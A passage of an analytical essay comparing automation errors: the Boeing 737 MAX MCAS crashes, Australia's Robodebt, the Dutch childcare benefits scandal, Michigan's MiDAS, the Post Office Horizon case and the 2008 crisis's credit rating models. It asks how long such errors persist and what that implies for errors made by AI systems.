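Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator, but only with the 0.6-degree movement. It didn't simulate the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, a false sensor reading or repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided they were no worse than a single one, since the pilot would undo each in turn. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Because of that rating, Boeing didn't have to do formal analyses that KNKT thinks would have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

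The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents but apparently never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports these details. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the evidence about the test pilot comes from Boeing's records.

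MCAS did what its designers had specified, so a programmer who checked every line of code against the requirements would have found nothing to correct. The error was in the requirements, and Leveson says such errors cause nearly all accidents involving software.

The MAX also had a more ordinary software fault. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have worked on every aircraft, but it appeared only if the airline had bought an optional display, as about 20 percent had. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety and put off the repair until 2020. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that suffered the first crash, hadn't bought the display. A working alert might not have prevented the crash, since the procedure for it called for no action from the pilots.

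### Two Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, which a proper installation test should have revealed. The engineer said the test had gone well, but the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements, the captain turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. When he turned it on again a few minutes later, the movements resumed almost at once. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The first officer flew because the captain's instruments were unreliable.

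This was a near miss, but the captain's report did not mention the cutout switches or the stall warning that had shaken his control column for the whole flight. The manager on duty thought it described a routine technical problem. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the same aircraft had crashed.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta at 6:20 on 29 October. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS activated more than 20 times in just over five minutes. The captain countered each activation with his thumb switch and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, while the first officer found and read out the unreliable airspeed checklist. Then the captain handed over control. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, which reversed less of each MCAS movement, and within a minute the stabiliser was almost at its nose-down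 limit. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### The 132 days

Suspicion fell on MCAS almost immediately. On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself. Few pilots had heard of MCAS before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes how regulators around the world afterwards had airlines pass on Boeing's instructions but didn't require formal training.

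Boeing began to redesign the software, and on 27 November it told an American pilots' union that this might take six weeks. It delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash. In January it still defended leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and proposed that pilots need only read about the revised version. The FAA had doubts but agreed to test the proposal in simulators on 13 March. In February, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

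Boeing and the FAA's delay is harder to blame on ignorance than AECL's. AECL spent months denying that its radiation machine could overdose anyone, while Boeing and the FAA knew within weeks which function had failed and that it needed a permanent repair.

### Fifteen more crashes

In December 2018, the FAA estimated how many more fatal accidents there would be if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The answer was 15.4 over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The calculation assumed that:

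- the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft
- it would fly for 30 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, or about 45, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019)
- 99 crews in 100 would react successfully to a false activation, and would do so within ten seconds, as AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports.

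The calculation depends most on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. If ten failed, it would give 154 crashes. By December, two Lion Air crews had faced the fault. One crashed, and the other recovered with the help of a third pilot. Neither had seen the new instructions, and two flights are a tiny sample, but the assumption still looks optimistic.

Even so, 15.4 was far above the FAA's limit. A result over 0.02 required at least an order to airlines, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, and the FAA had already issued one. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft on the grounds that the agency had believed the order was enough, Aerospace America reported. The FAA expected Boeing's repair by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told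 the committee's staff that "Pilots are part of the system". He said he didn't know the details of the estimate, and the committee never learned which senior officials did.

The estimate also implies a much smaller risk over a few months than over 30 years. If 4,800 aircraft have 15.4 crashes in 30 years, that is about one crash for every 9,400 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft flying for one year). The few hundred MAXs in service would fly perhaps 240 aircraft-years between December and July, so the chance of another crash before the repair would be two or three percent.

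But by December one aircraft had already crashed, and the fleet had flown only about 200 aircraft-years, assuming Boeing delivered the aircraft at a steady pace. A single crash can't establish a rate, but it was a strong reason to doubt an estimate of one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. This was another example of Flyvbjerg's inside view, because the FAA reasoned from how pilots ought to react when the fleet's own short record suggested a much higher crash rate.

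### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. When the final report came out, Ethiopia's transport minister said the left sensor had failed just after take-off (ENA, 2022). According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian accident investigators' report (EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022) attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands based on the sensor's false reading.

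America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed with parts of this. It found that something, most likely a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report omitted the evidence for this. It also thought the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to trim it by hand. Even if recovery was possible, the FAA had been counting on 99 crews in 100 to manage it.

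China was the first country to ground the MAX, on 11 March. That day the FAA told other countries that the aircraft was still fit to fly. By 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded it too, and airlines elsewhere had stopped flying it. That evening the FAA said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

Meanwhile, investigators worked overnight on satellite data from the Ethiopian flight, according to an FAA statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami that the traces of the two flights matched. Searchers had also found a part at the crash site which showed that the flaps were retracted, as they had to be for MCAS to work. Bahrami immediately told the FAA's acting head to ground the fleet. Canada grounded the plane that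 day, shortly before the FAA announced its decision at 3 p.m. The simulator tests of Boeing's training proposal had been scheduled for the same day.

### Why there was no third crash

Nobody can overlook the loss of an airliner, whereas a radiation burn can be mistaken for a side effect of treatment. The Lion Air flight recorder had also preserved a detailed record of the first flight, so investigators could recognise the same pattern in satellite data from the Ethiopian flight before they had read its recorders. After that match, nobody could credibly call the first crash a one-off.

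Few people had to agree before the flights stopped. The 387 aircraft belonged to 59 airlines, and each country could protect passengers in its own airspace by banning the type without waiting for the FAA or Boeing. Airlines lost money but could leave the aircraft parked, which made the flights much easier to stop cleanly than a power grid.

The fault also struck one aircraft at a time. All 387 shared the same design, which made it a common-mode error, but each needed its own sensor failure to trigger it. That left time to learn from one crash before the next. If a particular date had triggered the fault, every MAX in the air might have dived on the same day, before regulators could ground the fleet.

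People who accept the locality argument can fairly say that correction limited the number of crashes. The FAA had estimated about 15 more without a repair, and there was one. Their opponents can fairly reply that correction didn't prevent that crash, which killed 157 people after Boeing and the FAA knew what was wrong.

However, the error would have stayed short of a catastrophe even without correction, because each aircraft carries a limited number of people. The FAA estimated that a fleet that was never repaired would have caused about 2,900 deaths over decades. That toll would have moved the MAX from "serious" to the bottom of "disastrous" on the scale of harm, still hundreds of times below a million deaths.

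### Normalised deviance and AI developers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the 1986 Challenger disaster to normalised deviance, the gradual acceptance of an unsafe practice. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets after earlier safe flights. The night before the launch, managers overruled those who feared that the seals would fail in freezing weather.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind such failures: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structures that keep safety information from the people who need it, and oversight that loses its independence. The paper uses the MAX mainly to illustrate the last. Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the certification work that the agency was supposed to oversee. Safety information also failed to reach people who needed it inside Boeing.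 The MAX's chief engineer told the committee that he hadn't learned of the test pilot's slow reaction until 2020.

False assurance from past success fits the MAX less well. The aircraft had been in service for only 17 months before the first crash, and nobody had seen MCAS misfire on flight after flight, as NASA had seen its seals wear. It's also unclear what the deviance was. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS and found no breach of the rules, and a draft FAA review agreed. The paper argues that normalisation happens through following rules, not breaking them, but then almost any bad decision made under pressure could count as normalisation. The House committee concluded more simply that the rules were at fault for allowing such an aircraft.

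The MAX case most resembles AI in its oversight. AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and much of the expertise needed to check them is inside the same companies. Aviation has stronger outside oversight, since dozens of regulators could ground the MAX against Boeing's wishes.

It is much less certain that AI companies are drifting towards disaster. The paper acknowledges that all three of its cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid it, and that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. It offers a useful test based on why companies revise their safety policies. If they are responding to new safety evidence, they are probably learning, but if they are following competitors, their standards are probably slipping.

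People might also take longer to correct an AI error, because the accidents it causes may look unrelated. Regulators grounded the MAX when a second crash looked just like the first. But one flaw in an AI model might cause a wrong dose in a hospital and a bad order on a stock exchange, and investigators might need many more than two accidents to find the common cause.

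## Automated benefit decisions that wrongly accused citizens

Between 1999 and 2019, public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain relied on automated systems while wrongly accusing people of debt, fraud or theft. In each case the accusations continued, usually for years, after victims had complained. Unlike an airliner crash, a false debt notice affects one household at a time, and the person who receives it may be the only one who knows it is wrong.

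### A year's pay divided by 26

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and that amount determined the fortnight's benefit. The tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. To compare the two, the software divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than what a person had reported, the software treated the difference as undeclared income.

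Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and draws benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging her A$26,000 income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated). The software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 a fortnight while on benefits, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 percent penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

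Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, so some people who received demands probably did owe money. But most of the errors hurt recipients, because people draw benefits mainly when they earn little, and averaging moves income from the fortnights when they earned more into the fortnights when they earned less. Students were especially likely to be affected, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

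### Who had to prove the debt

The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but with a human check. Compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for details before deciding whether a debt existed, according to an extract from the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia reprinted. Robodebt dropped this step. The department gave recipients an income figure and demanded the money unless they produced evidence against it, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier.

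This reversed the burden of proof, since a creditor normally has to show that a debt exists. Many recipients no longer had their payslips, and others didn't understand what the department was asking for. One casual worker told a Senate committee, in evidence quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), that the welfare agency had told them to guess their earnings. The agency later claimed they owed a huge debt, and sending in their payslips made no difference.

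The reversal also hid the error from the department. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1,000 people, and 200 of them find the documents to prove it wrong. The department's records then show 800 debts that nobody has disproved, so the system appears to be right 80 percent of the time when it was wrong every time. An agency's accounts record a false debt the same way as a real one, and if the person pays, the payment counts as money saved.

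### Four years of Robodebt

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the proposal a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal difficulty. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

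By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was already looking into it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, so it resumed and ran for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, and said there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute Withnell or Wilson.

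Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling cancelled or reduced one person's debt, but the software kept calculating everyone else's the same way. The tribunal didn't routinely publish these decisions, so people who appealed often didn't know that others had already won. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations, including that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings of this kind and that agencies bring them to the attention of senior staff.

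A legal challenge ended the scheme. In September 2019, while the government was facing lawsuits, its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November, in a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the government agreed to a court order stating that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Robodebt had lasted more than four years, almost three of them after the criticism became intense. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted the inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

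### What Robodebt cost

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment approving the first settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). The average claim was about A$4,070, which could ruin somebody living on benefits but was hardly enough to justify a lawyer's fees. This helps explain why so many people paid. Some recipients went without food or took their own lives, but the number of deaths the scheme contributed to is unknown.

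The first settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. SBS reported that it didn't take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. They and the government then agreed on another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

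The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That roughly equals the A$1.763 billion of unlawful claims plus the two settlements and their legal and administrative costs, so most of the "cost" was money the government had no right to claim.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved two different problems, which people often combine when they describe it as the work of a discriminatory algorithm. One was a computer model that helped the Tax Office choose whom to check, and the other was a set of rules about how much money to take back.

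The Dutch Tax Office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, the Tax Office treated dual nationality and foreign origins as signs of risk, so families with a migration background were more likely to be suspected.

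The recovery rules were harsh regardless of how officials had chosen a family. The Tax Office interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid €500 of her own share might have to return the whole €10,000. If officials decided she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they also refused her an affordable payment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

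The Tax Office reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother, covering eight years of childcare, and only part of this was justified. It also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare allowances. From 2017 until 2022, it took so much of her wages that she had €1,359 left from a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports these details from a judgment in The Hague that made the state liable to her three children as well. The court considered the family an exceptional case, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

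The recovery rules probably caused most of the damage. If the Tax Office had reclaimed only the missing €500, a parent wrongly flagged by the model would have lost an afternoon looking for receipts. The false accusations also began in 2005, eight years before the Tax Office started using the model. The model influenced who suffered, which made the scandal discriminatory as well as cruel, but it was not the reason a family could lose its home over one missing document.

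Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the Tax Office and now the minister in charge of compensation, was one of the officials who warned early that the office was treating parents unjustly. The unjust treatment continued until the parents' lawyers, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament forced the government to respond. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

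About 70,000 people have applied for help and the state has recognised 44,000 of them as victims, according to the October 2026 NPO Radio 1 interview *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. IamExpat's figure of 26,000 families is lower because it covers only those falsely accused of fraud. Officials told the Dutch senate that every recognised parent gets at least €30,000 and that the average after a full assessment is about €40,400 (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

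Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim additional damages, but the process has become stuck at this stage. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received compensation. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), about 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to use faster routes. In September Palmen told the foundation that handles most claims to settle 675 claims a month, up from 300. The budget has grown to nearly €12 billion. Palmen still hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government will probably miss that date.

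### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Unlike Robodebt, which mostly claimed that people owed debts, MiDAS determined that people had committed fraud.

MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Sometimes it averaged a worker's earnings across the weeks of a three-month period. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they had found work. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. State law let the agency demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received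 $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its own findings. It began with 22,427 that the computer had made alone, and found no fraud in about 93 percent of them. The complete review, which the agency finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 findings from less than two years:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share the agency reversed |
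|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44 percent |

That comes to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. A 44 percent error rate is still very high for decisions that involved a person, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about relying on human approval.

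MiDAS stopped deciding fraud cases alone in August 2015, 22 months after it started and four months after claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. This was the fastest correction of the four cases, but compensation took much longer. The state refunded roughly $21 million and fought a separate claim for damages up to its supreme court, which ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could sue. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

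Australia introduced Robodebt in July 2015, a month before Michigan gave up fully automatic fraud findings. Both systems spread people's earnings evenly over time and counted a failure to respond against them. Correcting MiDAS did not protect people in Australia, whose government was just starting to make much the same mistake. This counts against the locality argument, which holds that each correction makes the next error rarer.

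### Horizon and the presumption of reliability

In 1999, the Post Office in Britain started using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran its branches and had to make up any money missing from their accounts. Bugs in Horizon could show shortfalls where no money was missing. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 people for theft, fraud or false accounting.

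English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors used to have to show that the computer was reliable, but Parliament repealed that requirement the year Horizon arrived. The subpostmasters couldn't easily find evidence of bugs because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, much as the Therac-25's manufacturer had told hospitals.

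A group of 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in its Horizon accounting software could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions only in 2024, after a television drama about Bates had caused a public outcry.

### Bad policy or bad software

One could object that most of this harm came from governments that chose unlawful or cruel policies and merely used computers to carry them out. If so, the cases are evidence about politics and have little to do with the errors AI systems might make.

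To distinguish policy errors from automation errors, it helps to ask whether careful clerks applying the same rules by hand would have done the same harm. If so, the case is mainly a policy error. If the harm depended on a machine miscalculating, or on nobody looking at its results, it is at least partly an automation error.

The Dutch recovery rules are a policy error by this test. Clerks applied them by hand, and the agency intended to take back the whole allowance, so the demands were not honest errors, even if officials were wrong about the families. The risk model's bias can count as an honest error if nobody wanted it, but its share of the harm is unknown. The scandal is therefore poor evidence of how much damage an automation error can do.

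Robodebt's false debts came from both a crude method and its automation. Staff had used income averaging sparingly, but automation made it the standard way to calculate a debt. Clerks who averaged everybody's income would have produced the same false debts, but they could not have produced as many. The department used to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year between tax and benefit records, and at its peak Robodebt sent about that many letters a week. A clerk might also have noticed that a student had worked only in the summer.

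Robodebt's software did what its designers had specified, as did MCAS on the 737 MAX and the program that kept selling during the flash crash. Anyone who excludes Robodebt for this reason would have to exclude the other two as well.

Robodebt still seems to have been an honest error, although the officials' dishonesty is a more serious reason to doubt this. Murphy wrote in 2021 that, given the choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up, but he hadn't seen the evidence that emerged later. The later findings show that two officials misled colleagues or investigators about the scheme, but they don't show that anyone wanted to bill people who owed nothing. The error lasted longer because people defended it dishonestly.

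MiDAS comes closer to a pure automation error. Fraud requires intent, which comparing wage records cannot establish, and a clerk reviewing the file could have noticed this. Treating a failure to respond as guilt was agency policy, but the agency left a machine to apply it.

Horizon is the strongest evidence that bad policy can't be the whole reason such errors last. The contract may have been harsh in making subpostmasters cover real losses, but the false losses came from ordinary software bugs. A clerk applying the same contract to correct accounts would not have found those losses. Yet exposing the bugs took much longer than ending Robodebt.

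### Damage that only the victims could see

| Case | People or findings affected | How long the error lasted | Who forced the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | about 433,000 people | over 4 years | recipients who sued |
| Dutch childcare benefits | about 44,000 recognised parents | about 14 years | parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament |
| MiDAS | about 44,000 false findings | 22 months for fully automatic decisions | claimants and a trade union |
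| Horizon | more than 900 people prosecuted | about 20 years until the High Court's ruling | 555 subpostmasters |

All four errors continued long after victims reported them, which counts against the premise that visible damage brings correction. The victims saw the damage from the start but had no power to change the system, and the institutions that did could treat each complaint as a debtor's excuse.

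Those institutions also gained from the errors, at least at first. Robodebt was a budget measure, and its false debts counted towards the savings. Michigan's penalties went into one of the agency's own funds, and subpostmasters paid the Post Office for losses that had never happened. An error that paid people too much would have shown up as a loss, and officials would have had a strong reason to look for the cause. Errors in the institution's favour therefore tend to last longer, even if nobody designed them to. This is a form of selection, and it weakens the premise that nothing selects for honest errors whose effects stay hidden.

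People who accept the locality argument can reply that these errors lasted only because the harm to each person was small or easy to dismiss. If a benefits system had killed 10,000 people in a week, no official could have explained it away. This is a good reason to think that sudden, conspicuous harm gets a faster response, but an error can also kill many people slowly. If a billion people used an AI system for medical advice, and a flaw in it raised each user's risk of dying by one in 10,000 a year, it would cause 100,000 extra deaths a year. These would be scattered among millions of ordinary deaths, and no doctor would see enough of them to notice a pattern. If correction took ten years, less than it took in the Netherlands or Britain, the error would kill a million people.

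The four cases may also make such errors seem more likely to be corrected than they are. These cases are on record because somebody eventually gathered enough victims to prove the system was wrong. Where nobody has done that, the false debts still look like real ones, and we cannot count them.

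## Whether the risk models behind the 2008 crisis count as automation error

Welfare agencies were slow to correct false debts partly because they gained from them. Banks and rating agencies also gained from an error before the 2008 financial crisis, because they earned fees on securities that looked much safer than they were. Their models badly underestimated how many American mortgages could fail together. When house prices fell and many did, the banking system nearly collapsed. The losses ran to trillions of dollars, hundreds of times the cost of the 2003 blackout, which makes this by far the most expensive automation error in the record if it counts as one.

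### From mortgages to triple-A securities

Banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into tranches, slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of mortgages, and selling the house recovers half of each defaulted loan. If 20 percent of the loans default, the pool loses $10 million. A junior tranche of $10 million absorbs the whole loss, so investors in the senior tranche of $90 million lose nothing unless more than 20 percent default.

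Rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded each tranche by its risk. Triple-A was the safest grade, and BBB was the lowest still considered suitable for cautious investors. BBB tranches were harder to sell than senior ones. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* describes how bankers solved this problem by buying BBB tranches from many pools, combining them into a new pool and dividing that into tranches too. The agencies rated most of the resulting collateralized debt obligation (CDO) triple-A, although it consisted largely of BBB tranches.

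The justification was diversification. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 20 fail is about one in 50 million. If they all depend on the same housing market and fail together, the chance is one in 20. A CDO's rating therefore depended heavily on how closely the agencies thought the failures were linked.

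### How a correlation became a rating

David Li of the RiskMetrics Group, a firm that sold risk models, developed a widely used way to estimate that link. In *On Default Correlation*, Li (1999) defined the correlation between two borrowers as the correlation between their times until default. He joined these times with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula does this using the normal distribution, or bell curve. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) explain in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* that banks and rating agencies used a family of models based on the Gaussian copula to estimate the probability of different losses on a pool.

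In the simplest version, every borrower has a score made up of the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and personal luck:

score = √r × economy + √(1−r) × luck

The economy and luck are independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold. The number r is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. If r is 0, only luck matters and defaults are independent. If r is 1, either everybody defaults or nobody does.

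In a very large pool, good and bad luck average out, so the share of borrowers who default depends only on the economy. The chance that this share is greater than x is:

N((N⁻¹(p) − √(1−r) · N⁻¹(x)) / √r)

The symbols mean:

- p is the chance that any one borrower defaults, here 5 percent
- x is the share of defaults at which the senior tranche starts to lose money, here 20 percent
- r is the correlation, between 0 and 1
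- N(z) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below z
- N⁻¹ reverses N, so N⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.645, because 5 percent of the bell curve lies below −1.645.

The expression inside the outer brackets gives how bad the economy has to be for exactly 20 percent of borrowers to default, and N gives the chance of an economy at least that bad. With r at 0.05, the economy would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations below average, which has a chance of about 0.01 percent, or one in 9,000. With r at 0.3, it would have to be only about 1.7 standard deviations below average, which has a chance of about 4 percent, or one in 23.

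An agency that set r at 0.05 could call the tranche extremely safe, while one that set it at 0.3 could not, even if they agreed on everything else about the mortgages. Both would expect 5 percent of borrowers to default on average, because r changes only how much the defaults cluster. This made a bad choice hard to notice. Years of steady house prices with few defaults fit either value fairly well, and the agencies had little data on how the riskier new mortgages performed when prices fell.

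Inputs other than the correlation could also be wrong. If lenders became careless and p rose from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of losses reaching the senior tranche would rise from 0.01 percent to about 2 percent with r at 0.05. With p at 10 percent and r at 0.3, the chance would be about 15 percent.

### How the ratings turned out

Moody's rated thousands of mortgage-related securities triple-A, at a time when hardly any American companies had that grade. It eventually downgraded most of the securities given that grade in one year of the boom. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the results disastrous. Investors who could wait might still get their money back, because a downgrade isn't a default. But many banks had bought the securities with loans, some of which they had to renew every night, so they could fail long before anyone knew how many homeowners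 would pay.

CDOs did particularly badly. Banks had expected losses in one part of the country to be offset by good loans elsewhere, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever risky mortgages were common. By 2009 CDOs accounted for about $542 billion of the nearly $1 trillion that financial institutions had lost since 2007. Most of the securities these institutions wrote down had started with a triple-A rating from at least one agency.

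The crisis also did severe damage outside finance. About four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the commission reported, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments.

The commission concluded that human action and inaction had caused the crisis, "not … Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire". It blamed supervisors who had ample power to stop reckless lending and didn't use it, especially the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The new securities had also concentrated risk in the financial system, though regulators thought they had spread it. The commission also blamed pay, because bonuses rewarded quick deals and nearly everyone who made or sold a CDO earned fees on the volume sold.

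The six Democrats among the ten commissioners endorsed the report and the other four dissented, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. The majority still partly blamed the models. They listed flawed computer models among the causes of Moody's failures and said that firms had let mathematical models replace judgement "in too many instances". The commission's best-known sentence is mostly about who was responsible, as was NERC's refusal to blame the blackout on an alarm processor.

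### What makes a model failure an automation error

A bank can lose money with a perfectly good model, for example if its managers ignore a warning or take a gamble that was worth taking. A model failure counts as an automation error here if it meets four conditions:

- The model's output was wrong, because of a fault in the code, the method or the inputs.
- Neither the people who built the model nor those who used it wanted the wrong output.
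- People acted on the output without an effective independent check.
- A correct output would probably have prevented much of the damage.

A failure can count as automation error even if the program did what its designers specified, as with Boeing's MCAS and Australia's Robodebt software. It can also count even if an analyst could apply the formula by hand with a printed table, since clerks could have averaged incomes by hand for Robodebt too.

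The ratings clearly meet the condition about wrong outputs. They also largely meet the one about independent checks, because so many organisations used similar models. Most CDO tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, but the second rating was hardly a check on the first if both agencies made the common-mode error of underestimating the correlation. The commission found that the agencies' views "tended to be in sync".

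Many investors also left the judgement to the agencies. The commission found that they relied on ratings "often blindly", and that rules sometimes required them to use ratings. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, admitted that the consistency of the ratings had lulled him into a sense of comfort. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it wasn't his job to decide whether the agencies' models had the right assumptions. Although the agencies formally published only opinions, investors had in practice delegated much of their decision-making to them, since a triple-A rating could be enough to determine where an investor put money.

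### Whether anyone wanted the wrong answer

The condition about intent is the hardest to settle. Accepting a low correlation was a choice, and everyone paid by volume had a reason to make it, because a lower correlation meant more triple-A securities and so more sales and fees. Griffin and Tang studied the adjustments that a rating agency made to its model's results, so some of the errors in the ratings may have come from people rather than the model.

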